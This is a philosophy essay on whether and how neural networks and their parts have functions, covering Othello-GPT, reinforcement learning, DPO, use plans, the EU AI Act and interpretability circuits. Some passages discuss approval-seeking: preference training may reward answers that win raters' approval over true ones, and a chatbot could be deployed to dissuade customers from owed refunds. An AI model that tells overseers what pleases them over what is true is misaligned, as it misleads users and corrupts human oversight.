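In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states which help with true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. However, a state can also persist because nothing disturbed it, which leaves a gap in the argument. Fine-tuning gives a new function only to the states that it strengthened, or that would have weakened if they had not helped, and identifying those states would require looking inside a real model.

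### Prediction and the Othello board

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. The loss there depends only on which piece of text came next, so it is not obvious how training could select for anything beyond the text. Their argument that it could is based on efficiency, since there are vastly more ways of describing a situation than there are situations. Suppose a text mentions the locations of a thousand towns, and writers have a thousand ways of stating a location. A network could memorise a million sentences, or it could store a thousand locations and a thousand phrasings. The second approach takes far less storage and also handles sentences the network has never seen, so training should favour it.

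They support this with a mathematical link between prediction and compression. With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a piece of text is the number of bits an ideal code would need to record it, so a network that predicts a text better could also compress it into a smaller file. The link is exact, but it doesn't imply two things the argument needs: that gradient descent will find the best compressor, and that the best compressor for ordinary prose is organised like the world the prose describes.

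The best evidence that this can happen comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any enemy discs that it traps in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", with no description of the board or the rules. The network learned to give high probability to legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

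To find out how, the team used probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts something using only the network's internal activity. Li's probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes had an error rate of 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board.

A probe can succeed without revealing anything that the network uses. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the activity might record only the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules during its own training and computes the position from them. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by editing the activity and seeing whether the output changes. Nanda and colleagues found directions in Othello-GPT's activity that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Coelho Mollo and Millière recount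 that when the researchers flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activity, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

The probes are evidence that the network has information about the board, and the edits are evidence that it uses that information. To show that the encoding has the *function* of tracking the board, one must also show that it is there because it tracks the board. This is easy to show for Othello-GPT because the weights started out random, only the prediction loss drove the updates, and the encoding lets the network predict legal moves.

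The case is harder to make for the rest of the world than for Othello. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games have fixed rules and a small set of pieces, whereas ordinary text is messy, and they limit their claim about pre-training to restricted domains. They don't discuss a further difference in what can be deduced from the text. Anyone can work out an Othello position from the list of moves without seeing a board, so the position is arguably a pattern in the text. But nobody can deduce a town's location from sentences about the town unless the people who wrote them got the location right.

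Researchers have found traces of such facts in ordinary language models. Williams describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from models' internal activity, and by Abdou and colleagues, who found a modest match between the activity that colour words produce and the arrangement of the colours themselves. But the match might be a by-product of tracking how people use colour words. If that use mirrors the colours, a network that tracks it will mirror them too, even if only the words explain its behaviour. To test whether the match is more than a by-product, Williams would ask whether the network exploits the match with the world in a way that explains its success at some task.

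Coelho Mollo and Millière's view also implies that adding visual input or a robot body does not by itself give a model new functions. SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break instructions into steps, gives the model no new functions, because the robot's successes and failures never changed the model's weights. Newer systems that learn from the results of physical actions could gain them. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the states of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, have the function of tracking anything in the world, because training selected only for matching. This is more puzzling, since training selected Othello-GPT only for prediction. If tracking the board can become a function because it helps with prediction, it is hard to see why tracking dogs could not become one because it helps to match pictures of dogs with their captions.

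### Producing the right output and bringing something about

Butlin's question is which machines are agents, but the answer helps to sort the functions that different kinds of training can give. It starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a piece of behaviour is an action if it has the right history of learning. In outline,

- some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment,
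- the system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and
- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. If the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. The correlation between the state and the pellets helps explain why the bird learned to peck then, so the state now has the function of indicating red pellets.

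Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, which compares each output with the correct one. Suppose some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern produces the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

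Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a network from 2015 that reached human level on Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score, and nothing tells it which move was correct. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, training shifts the estimate in the direction of the error

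R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that DQN rates best there, and γ is a discount on future rewards. Imagine a game in which fetching a key earns nothing, but opening a door with the key earns 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let each update remove the whole error. After the first successful game, the estimate for opening the door is 10 and the estimate for fetching the key is still 0. In the second game, the error for fetching the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. DQN now values fetching the key at 9, although that action has never earned a point. If it could instead grab a coin worth 2 points and end the game, it would go for the key.

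Butlin calls this "sensitivity to instrumental value" and makes it a condition of being an agent. AlexNet could not have acquired it, because its answers during training never affected which picture came next.

On Butlin's account, parts of both networks have functions, because a part's function is whatever effect caused training to preserve it. Supervised learning compares an output with a target, so it can give a part the function of helping to produce the right output. What people later do with the label "panda" had no influence on AlexNet's weights and cannot be part of what those weights are for. In reinforcement learning, the consequences of an output return as feedback, so a part can acquire the function of causing a later result, such as the door opening, and the system as a whole can then have a goal.

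Pre-training belongs with supervised learning here. The text in the training data stays the same whatever the model predicts, and no reader's reaction affects the weights. So pre-training alone could not give a base model the function of informing or deceiving anyone, even if it gives some of the model's states the function of tracking facts. DPO seems to belong with them, because it trains on stored pairs of answers and the model's own outputs have no consequences during training. If so, the toy case shows how a model could acquire the function of producing true answers, but not the function of getting people to believe the truth.

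Reinforcement learning on whole answers is harder to classify. Each piece of text the model generates becomes part of its input for the next piece, and the score comes at the end, which resembles the example of the key and the door. But Butlin also discusses programs that repeatedly choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Although these programs learn from rewards, most are not agents, because their choices never change the situation they face next. If a whole answer counts as one output, a chatbot that earns a reward for each answer resembles these programs. A model that learns by running code, reading the result and trying again is much more clearly an agent.

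On this view, two networks can behave identically but have different functions. For example, supervised learning could train a second network to copy a game-playing agent's recorded moves. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. The original fetches a key because that helps it open a door, but the copy fetches it only because that was the correct output in its training data. Anyone who thinks such differences should depend on what a system can do now will find this hard to accept. They will find it even harder to accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that a network whose weights came about by pure chance would have no functions.

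### Text, beliefs or the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the selection condition to argue against conclusions like Coelho Mollo and Millière's. It holds that the internal states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of outputs.

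The DPO formula illustrates the point about beliefs, since it contains the judges' choice between A and B but nothing about which answer is true. Suppose the judges are right about 95% of the questions. A model that always gave the true answer would match their choice 95% of the time, while one that always gave the answer they believed would match it every time. When the judges are wrong, training therefore favours the answer they believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges usually hold their beliefs because those beliefs are true, so truth still explains most of the selection. This reply helps only where the judges' mistakes are rare or haphazard. If the judges share a misconception, training will reliably reward it, and a model can learn to repeat it.

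A better reply is that some feedback doesn't come from human judgement. When a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code, the score doesn't depend on what anyone believes at the time. People still wrote the check, and it may accept wrong answers, so one could say that the model's function is only to pass it. But for a task like long multiplication, passing a good check is nearly the same as being right.

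The claim about co-occurrence statistics is a weaker objection than it seems, because one state can have several functions along the same causal chain. The heart, for example, has the function of contracting and, by doing so, of pumping blood. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board may likewise have the function of tracking the position and, by doing so, of getting the statistics of the moves right. To establish that these functions conflict, critics would have to show that a network's states capture the statistics without tracking anything that produces them. This is more plausible for much of ordinary prose than for Othello.

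The objection presupposes that training gives networks functions, because on a teleosemantic theory a state can represent co-occurrence statistics only if it has the function of carrying information about them. The paper's disagreement is therefore about which functions the states have.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection and asks what that selection depends on. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so selection of the detector depends on actual flies. A language model's training selects for suitable text. Raters care about facts, but the model receives their verdict on a piece of writing. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters' connection to it. Teleosemantics gained credibility by explaining frogs, bees and bacteria, which deal with the world directly, and on this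 view it loses its force when people apply it to a system that does not.

Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and dust storms have replaced rain. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written by the settlers.

This example illustrates well how the model depends on text, but it doesn't show that the model's states lack functions concerning the world. On Mars, a frog's detector would also go on responding to small dark moving things whether or not they were food, and only many generations of selection could change that. Millikan would say that the frog's detector was no longer in its Normal conditions, and could say the same of the model. If anything, calling the model's suggestion a mistake suggests that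 the model is supposed to get something right.

The complaint about borrowing is stronger. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point again to uranium, which most people also know only through others. But people who learn about uranium from books have already dealt directly with metal, heat and illness, and Cojocariu holds that such experience connects language to the world. A child learns what "hot" means partly from getting burnt. The uranium example shows that indirect contact is enough for someone who also has direct contact with other things, but not that it would be enough on its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on human intermediaries.

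This difference may matter for meaning, but probably not for function. Cojocariu says that in biology the standard always comes from the organism's own struggle to survive, never from another creature's judgement. Mating displays are a counterexample, because they clearly have a function, and a male bird's display succeeds or fails by how females respond to it. But the comparison also raises a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because a display that attracts females by exaggerating the male's health has done its job. If raters are to a chatbot what females are to the male bird, then training gives the chatbot's answers the function of winning the raters' approval, and the answers have the function of being true only to the extent that raters can tell whether they are.

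## The view that designers and users decide what a network is for

If training rewards a chatbot for winning its raters' approval, then on the selected-effects theory its answers may be for winning approval, even if the developers wanted true answers. Many people will think this is wrong because a neural network is an artifact, like a corkscrew. A corkscrew is for pulling corks because people make and use it for that. On the intention-based theory of artifact functions, developers and users likewise decide what a network is for, and training is just how developers build it.

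The theory easily explains why the first corkscrew was already for pulling corks, although no earlier corkscrew had pulled one. A corkscrew that has lost its point still has that function, because its maker's intention doesn't depend on its present condition. The theory also explains why a complete physical description seems to leave purpose out. Someone could know exactly how steam moves every part of an engine without knowing whether the engine is for draining a mine or running a mill.

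It is harder to say whose intentions count. They can't only be the designer's, because people also use things that nobody designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sharp-edged shell that someone uses, unaltered, to scrape hides. But if every use created a function, a corkscrew wedged under a door for one evening would acquire the function of a doorstop.

### Use plans

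The philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas address this problem with the idea of a use plan, which they develop most fully in their book *Technical Functions* (2010). A use plan is a series of actions with an artifact, meant to achieve a goal. To open a bottle with a corkscrew, for example, the plan is to twist it into the cork and pull. Houkes and Vermaas think designing consists mainly of working out use plans and passing them on. It often involves making a new object, but it doesn't have to.

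On their account, a person can justifiably ascribe the function of doing F to an artifact, relative to a use plan, if

- the person believes that the artifact can do F, and that the plan succeeds partly because of this capacity,
- the person can justify these beliefs, for instance from tests, scientific knowledge or the word of experts, and
- the people who developed the plan chose the artifact for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

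Suppose a library puts a chatbot on its website to tell visitors about opening hours. The plan is for visitors to type a question, read the reply and come when the library is open. If the staff chose the chatbot because it gave correct times in their tests, and tell visitors how to use it, they can justifiably say that its function is to give correct times.

The requirement to communicate the plan excludes the doorstop, because the party guest who improvised it had no plan to pass on. The shell meets the requirement if people taught one another to scrape hides with shells.

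Houkes and Vermaas require a function ascription to be justified, so a maker's wish alone cannot create a function. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for predicting the winning numbers in a fair lottery. If the company's intention were enough, the chatbot would have that function and would malfunction whenever it predicted wrongly. On their account, nobody can justifiably ascribe the function to it, because nobody has good reason to believe it can predict the numbers. However, a company whose tests were careful but misleading could justifiably ascribe a function that its chatbot was never able to perform.

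This is a theory of when people are entitled to ascribe a function to something, which is not obviously the same as a theory of when the thing has that function. Harvey's contemporaries could have good reasons for their view of what the heart was for and still be wrong. Anyone who thinks that artifacts have functions in the same sense as hearts do will want to know whether the careful company was right, as well as whether it was reasonable.

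Houkes and Vermaas also challenge the selected-effects theory in *Ascribing Functions to Technical Artefacts* (2003). They point out that biology has a well-developed and generally accepted theory of how organs came to be as they are, but no such theory exists for artifacts. They also argue that a good theory must account for new kinds of artifacts. The first telephone had a function on the day it was finished, so its function can't depend on what earlier telephones did.

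Millikan holds that an invention, such as the new kind of can opener, gets its function from its inventor's intention. Her account therefore assigns nearly the same functions as the intention-based theory, but it explains the authority of intentions by a history of selection. Others appeal to history without appealing to intentions. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton calls the view that makers' intentions fix an artifact's function "fatally flawed". Eaton also rejects accounts based on current uses or capacities, and instead applies Millikan's historical model to artifacts.

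Innovation is less of a problem for the selected-effects theory when the artifact is a trained network. Even the first network of a new kind goes through a vast number of updates before anybody uses it, so it has a history even if it has no predecessors. The problem returns when people give a trained network a new use. For example, a company can take a model that learned only to predict text and immediately use it to sort customer complaints. If sorting complaints is now the model's function, it did not get that function from its training.

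### Parts that nobody put there

The intention-based theory usually extends from whole artifacts to their parts. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), the strip has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there for that purpose. Engineers chose a language model's layout and training objective, but its internal states emerged in training, and nobody put them there for any purpose.

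In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman concludes that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. According to Williams, Hurshman argues that such functions require designers to have beliefs about what the parts do, which the engineers who build these networks lack. This looks right under Houkes and Vermaas's conditions. If ascribing a function to a part requires a justified belief about its capacities, nobody can ascribe one to a part that nobody has identified.

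However, this conclusion oddly implies that a state could acquire a function without any change in the network or how it handles text. Suppose researchers later discover a state that tracks whether a text is in French and start to rely on it. The missing beliefs now exist, so the state could have a function. It seems more natural to say that the researchers found out what the state was already doing for the network.

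Williams defends a version of the theory that allows this in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk for the 2026 conference of the ESPP, the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. It introduces "deployment functions", which it defines at two levels:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system.

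Designers' and users' intentions directly determine only the function of the whole system. A company that deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions gives it the function of answering them, even if its training task was to predict text. Any state that helps it answer them by tracking, say, which cities are capitals then has the function of tracking capitals, whether or not anyone at the company knows that the state exists.

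Williams supports this with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Materials scientists have traced this durability to minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. Williams argues that the minerals had the function of forming those structures, even though the Romans didn't know about them, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

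The example is a convincing reply to Hurshman, since it is hard to see why the builders' ignorance of chemistry should matter. It is less useful against the selected-effects theory. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because earlier piers made with it had lasted, then the minerals were there partly because of what they did, and a history of selection explains their function just as well. Separating the two theories requires a case in which selection favoured one effect and people now want another.

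Such cases occur in neural networks. Suppose the model that now sorts complaints has a state that distinguishes praise from criticism, and that this state persisted in training because it helped to predict the next piece of text. A customer writes, "Wonderful, it broke on the first day", and the state registers praise. This is an error by the standard of deployment, because the state is supposed to pick out unhappy customers, but it may not be one by the standard of training if reviews that open like this usually continue as praise.

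### Williams's three tests

Williams argues that a theory of functions for AI systems should allow for malfunction, allow for misrepresentation, and suit the explanations that researchers are trying to give. The selected-effects theory also passes two of these three tests.

Deployment functions are meant to pass the malfunction test because the whole system is supposed to do something, so a part that stops making its characteristic contribution has failed. On a bare causal-role account, the part has only begun to play a different role. Misrepresentation works the same way. A state whose function is to carry information about capitals misrepresents which city is the capital when it fails to carry that information.

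But the definition shares a problem with Wright's formula. It gives a part the function of doing F if the part contributes *by doing F*, and a part that has stopped doing F no longer contributes that way. The word "characteristic" may solve this for occasional failures. A state that usually tracks capitals but sometimes gets one wrong still has a usual contribution, and it falls short of that contribution when it errs. The same goes for a single corrupted copy of a model, since the other copies show what the part normally does. A part that fails in every copy and on every occasion is harder to account for. It has no usual contribution, and so apparently no component function to fail at, although the system as a whole could still be failing at its own function.

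The third test is supposed to favour deployment functions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. Williams observes that these aims are largely ahistorical. Researchers usually want to know how a part contributes to what the model does today, regardless of what the part did in training.

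The researchers' own descriptions support half of this view. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that describing a component's "functional role" means identifying what makes it active, what happens afterward, or preferably both. It also warns that collecting the inputs that activate a component most strongly reveals only a correlation, so researchers need causal evidence too. None of this requires a history of selection or anyone's intentions. A researcher could establish everything that a component causes without knowing what the company that deployed the model wanted, but intentions become relevant when the researcher calls some of those effects failures.

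Training history matters to some of the same practical aims. OpenAI's staff had to examine past training rewards to get rid of the goblins. Williams could fairly reply that they were explaining how a habit arose, not what any internal state represents. But Williams lists reducing unwanted behaviour among the aims of interpretability, and in this case that required knowing the training history.

Deployment functions also make meaning depend on people's thoughts, which teleosemantic theories were meant to avoid. For example, a network's states would be about capitals only because people want answers about capitals. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* similarly describes a thermostat's metal strip as a representation *for us*, because we use the thermostat for a purpose. This account is not circular as long as human thoughts get their meaning in some other way, but it cannot show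 that a network's states mean something in their own right.

### Designed to tell the truth

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts this dependence and uses it to argue that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false. It starts with a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and each get automated messages from the same bank addressed to "Samuel". No one is thinking of either man when the bank's computer sends a message, but each "Samuel" still refers to only one of them, because the bank and its customers set up the system for that purpose.

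A chatbot's use of names is harder to explain. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers, each of whom learned the name from another, leading back to the person. Steffen Koch argues that language models join such chains when they learn from people's writing. The essay denies this, on the grounds that training uses the writing only as data about which words follow which. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which doesn't involve what their authors meant.

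The essay concludes that the designers' intentions determine what a language model is for instead. It borrows Millikan's term and holds that a language model's proper function is to produce true sentences relevant to the user's question. On this view, a thermostat that displays the right temperature is displaying a truth, although it has no intentions, because its designers built it to do so. Likewise, ChatGPT's false answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation would be false in the full sense, and it would also be a failure to do what ChatGPT's designers made it to do.

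This use of "proper function" is closer to Millikan's than it may look, given her view of inventions. But it depends on a claim about what the makers' purposes were. Besides truth, developers want their models to be pleasant, safe and profitable, and OpenAI wanted one of its personalities to be playful. If designers want several things, it takes further argument to show that truth is the one that gives the sentences their meaning.

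Meaning could come from sources other than design. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* also draws on Millikan, but applies her theory to language itself. Grindrod argues there that a model's outputs are meaningful because they depend on a linguistic system that already exists. On this kind of account, "Canberra" can refer to Canberra in a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot's designers never thought about truth.

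The essay and Williams differ on whether a network's origin matters. According to the essay, an accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody had designed or trained on human writing, would not produce truths. On Williams's definition, use is enough to give something a function, so if somebody found the duplicate and used it to answer questions, it would have that function, much as a shell can become a scraper when someone uses it as one.

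The two also differ on whether wanting a system to do something is enough to give it that function. The essay stresses that the designers of language models succeeded, and seems to treat this success as essential. Williams's definition of a system's function doesn't require success, so the lottery chatbot would have the function of predicting the numbers. None of its parts would have a corresponding function, because none of them contributes to predicting a fair lottery. It is strange, but perhaps tolerable, for a machine to have a function that none of its parts helps to perform.

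### When people want different things

Several groups of people usually shape a chatbot before anyone talks to it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes this process as successive layers of human intention. The company that trains the model selects the data, designs the architecture and shapes the model's behaviour with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company that deploys it, often a different one, chooses the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards, or decides to leave safeguards out. After deployment, people remain responsible for checking whether the system causes harm.

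The paper describes machine learning as a process that takes data and an intended goal and finds the best algorithm for reaching it. This description overstates how directly intentions determine behaviour, as OpenAI's trouble with goblins illustrates.

People may want a model for incompatible purposes even when each of them gets the model they wanted. Suppose a developer builds an honest assistant, an airline deploys it to talk customers out of claiming refunds, and a customer uses it to find out whether a refund is due. The chatbot correctly tells the customer that the airline owes them money. Since Williams's definition covers designing, deploying and using, the chatbot has all three functions, and the same reply fulfils the developer's and the customer's but fails at the airline's.

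The reply succeeds relative to one purpose and fails relative to another, so there is no contradiction. Houkes and Vermaas likewise treat a function as always relative to a use plan. But whether the chatbot is working properly then depends on whose purpose is meant, and the theory gives no reason to put the developer's purpose above the airline's. Having several purposes is not a problem for *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, since several parties can share responsibility for a single reply.

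Unforeseen uses cause a related problem. If only designers' intentions counted, and a text predictor turned out to be good at translation, translating would be a lucky side effect, however many people came to depend on it. If any use counts, as Williams's definition implies when taken literally, then the corkscrew becomes a doorstop when someone props a door open with it for an evening, and the theory fails the accident test. Houkes and Vermaas take a reasonable middle position. A user who works out a reliable plan for translating with the model, and teaches it to others, has done some designing. People can then justifiably say that the model is for translating, relative to that plan. The same holds for a fraudster who teaches others to write convincing scam emails with it.

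The developer of a general-purpose model deliberately leaves its use open. One could say that the model's function is to do whatever the user asks, within limits that the developer sets. Millikan gives the chameleon's skin a similar function, which is to match whatever surface is underneath it. The user's request then fixes a more specific function for each reply. If someone wants to look up Kalai's dissertation, the reply is supposed to contain the real title, but if a novelist asks for a convincing fake, it is supposed to contain an invented one. The same string of words could therefore fail the first user and satisfy the second.

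Such a broad function covers far more than any model can do. If the model's function extends to every request, including one for tomorrow's lottery numbers, then the model constantly falls short in ways that no repair could fix. Developers could limit the function to what they have good reason to think the model can do, as Houkes and Vermaas would require, but for a model with thousands of uses, they will have tested only some of them.

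The functions of a model's parts may vary less between uses than the function of the whole model. A state that tracks whether a text is in French can help with translating, tutoring and sorting mail. The system has a different purpose in each case, but the state contributes in the same way. The functions of other states may vary more. A state that distinguishes praise from criticism could help one company find unhappy customers and another generate fake reviews, in which case identical states in identical copies of the model would have different functions.

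### Purpose in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have to settle whose purpose counts, because legal duties depend on it. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, leaves the decision mainly to the provider. This is roughly the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation.

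The provider's private hopes therefore matter little. The Act's definition is close to Houkes and Vermaas's idea that designers have to communicate a use plan, but it doesn't require anyone to have good reason to think the plan will work. Other articles address this by setting accuracy and testing requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that doesn't fit a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider such misuse when they assess risks. In the doorstop example, a provider may have to plan for people who wedge corkscrews under doors, but planning for this use doesn't make it the corkscrew's purpose. Deployers can change a system's purpose, however. If a company gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the Act treats that company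 as the provider, with the provider's duties. This could apply to an employer who turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants.

General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, and the Act defines them without mentioning anyone's intentions. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems, regardless of how the provider markets it. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 give a rough criterion that the model's training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and that it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the category if it can do only a narrow range of tasks. The model's classification therefore depends on its capacities, while the provider's stated purpose matters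 for how the law treats a system built from it.

The Act also refers to malfunction in its definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act never defines "malfunctioning". The word could mean a failure to serve the intended purpose, but an event can qualify without a malfunction because the definition also covers incidents. If a chatbot's advice leads to a death, for example, the event can qualify even if the chatbot did exactly what its provider built it to do.

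## Views that need no history, and views that deny networks have functions

The AI Act classifies general-purpose models by what they can do, whatever their makers intended. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a similar treatment for the parts of a system in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He rejects the idea behind the existence test, arguing that a thing's function explains why it is there only if somebody put it there for that reason. He imagines a ruin where a stone fragment once fell onto a mosaic and stuck upright. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so the fragment has a function, but that isn't why it is there. According to Cummins, functions in science explain how a larger system does what it does.

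An assembly line shows the idea. To explain how the line can produce a car, we break production down into simpler tasks and say who does each one. A worker may also whistle or tell jokes, but the worker's function on the line is whichever task we cite in the explanation. In general, a part has the function of doing F in a system, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if

- the part can do F in that system, and
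- the analysis adequately explains the capacity to do G partly by citing the part's capacity to do F.

This is the causal-role function that biologists sometimes have in mind. The investigator chooses G, and the heart's function depends on that choice. Its function is to pump if G is transporting oxygen, but it may be to make a thumping sound if G is some psychological effect of hearing one's own heartbeat.

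This seems to allow too many functions, since one could also analyse the circulatory system's capacity to make noise. Cummins replies that the analysis would be nearly pointless, because each part just adds its own noise. Talk of functions is more useful the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, and the more they differ in kind, because the parts' organisation then explains more. By this measure, a network's capacity to write working code is an excellent subject for functional analysis, because the network does it through multiplications and additions, while its capacity to warm the server room is a poor one, because each chip just adds some heat.

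Cummins sets designers' intentions aside, partly because a system's actual functions may differ from the intended ones. He gives complex computers as an example. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, makes Cummins's account more precise by requiring details of the mechanism, such as where a part is located, when it acts, and how it fits into the levels above and below it.

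### How researchers find out what a part of a network does

Interpretability researchers largely work this way. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, borrows a definition from the philosophy of science and defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Researchers call such a mechanism a circuit when it occurs in a neural network.

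Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe some unusually complete circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The team, at OpenAI, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace. In one task, the model had to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could do this with every other part's activity fixed at its average. The set they found had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

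The circuit begins in an early layer with a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer contains an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. This head uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the quoted text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed.

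The classifier's function, relative to this explanation, is to distinguish the two marks. The researchers had trained the model themselves, but they didn't need to know which updates had strengthened the classifier, or why, to establish its role. They used the training data only as a sample of ordinary text, mainly to calculate the averages.

The same approach let Gao and colleagues predict a failure in another task, where the model had to end a simple list with one closing bracket and a list within a list with two. One component responds to opening brackets, and an attention head averages its response over all the text so far. A high average makes a later head signal a list within a list. Suppose the response is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets then give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 pieces but only 0.05 in a text of 40, which is lower than the 0.1 that one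 opening bracket gives in the shorter text. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would go wrong on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

A part can have different functions relative to different capacities. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three attention heads in a Llama model that belong to its circuits for all six tasks studied. One of them directs 34% of its attention to the digits when the task is addition, and 47% to the names when the task involves names. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), even a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

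An investigator can choose which capacity to explain but can still be wrong about what explains it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied how a small model continues "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and removing one component makes "his" the most probable word instead. Six components on their own raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the researchers removed the other components only partially, in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six components favour "her" but don't suppress the competing predictions. An account with 150 components was still incomplete but did much better on the same test, with a probability of 0.443. The six-component account is therefore not adequate by Cummins's definition, and anyone who relied on it would miss real functions.

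The choice of capacity may also affect what counts as a part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons, attention heads and other obvious units often don't match meaningful roles, so researchers look for other ways to divide a network. Craver accepts that functions depend on an investigator's perspective but regards the levels of a mechanism as real. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that these two views are incompatible, because if functions depend on perspective, so do the levels.

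### Whether a causal role can go wrong

The usual objection is that Cummins's theory, like Wright's formula, fails the malfunction test. On Cummins's theory, a part has the function of doing F only if it can do F, so a heart too diseased to pump would not have the function of pumping and could not count as malfunctioning when it fails to pump. Neander concludes that physiologists can't be relying on Cummins's notion as originally defined, even when they explain how bodies work, because they also need a notion of normal function.

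The natural reply is that the capacity we choose to explain supplies a standard. If we want to explain how a model closes lists correctly, the bracket counter falls short whenever the model closes one incorrectly. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, develops a reply of this kind by pointing out that "can" always leaves some conditions unstated. An engineer may say that a rocket with an empty tank can launch, meaning that it needs only fuel and the press of a button. If an intruder is about to press the button, the engineer's supervisor may say that the rocket can't launch, because it has no fuel. A failing heart can't pump efficiently unaided, but it may be able to with medication or surgery. Its pumping still explains how well the blood circulates, so it still has its causal-role function. It is dysfunctional because it needs more help than normal to perform that function.

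This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't settle which conditions are normal. The bracket counter works only on short text, so whether it is defective depends on whether normal conditions include long lists. Conley deliberately leaves this open and mentions statistics, evolutionary history and designers' intentions as possible standards. Williams's deployment functions settle it by making the relevant capacity depend on people's purposes. A researcher who wanted only to explain how the model closes short lists would have no reason to call the circuit defective.

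Some defenders of causal-role functions think the theory doesn't need to pass this test. According to Conley, Boorse holds that a can opener that can't open cans has the *intended* function of opening them but not the function itself. This seems odd for can openers, but it suits much interpretability research, where researchers can predict an error without deciding whether anything is broken.

### Representation without history

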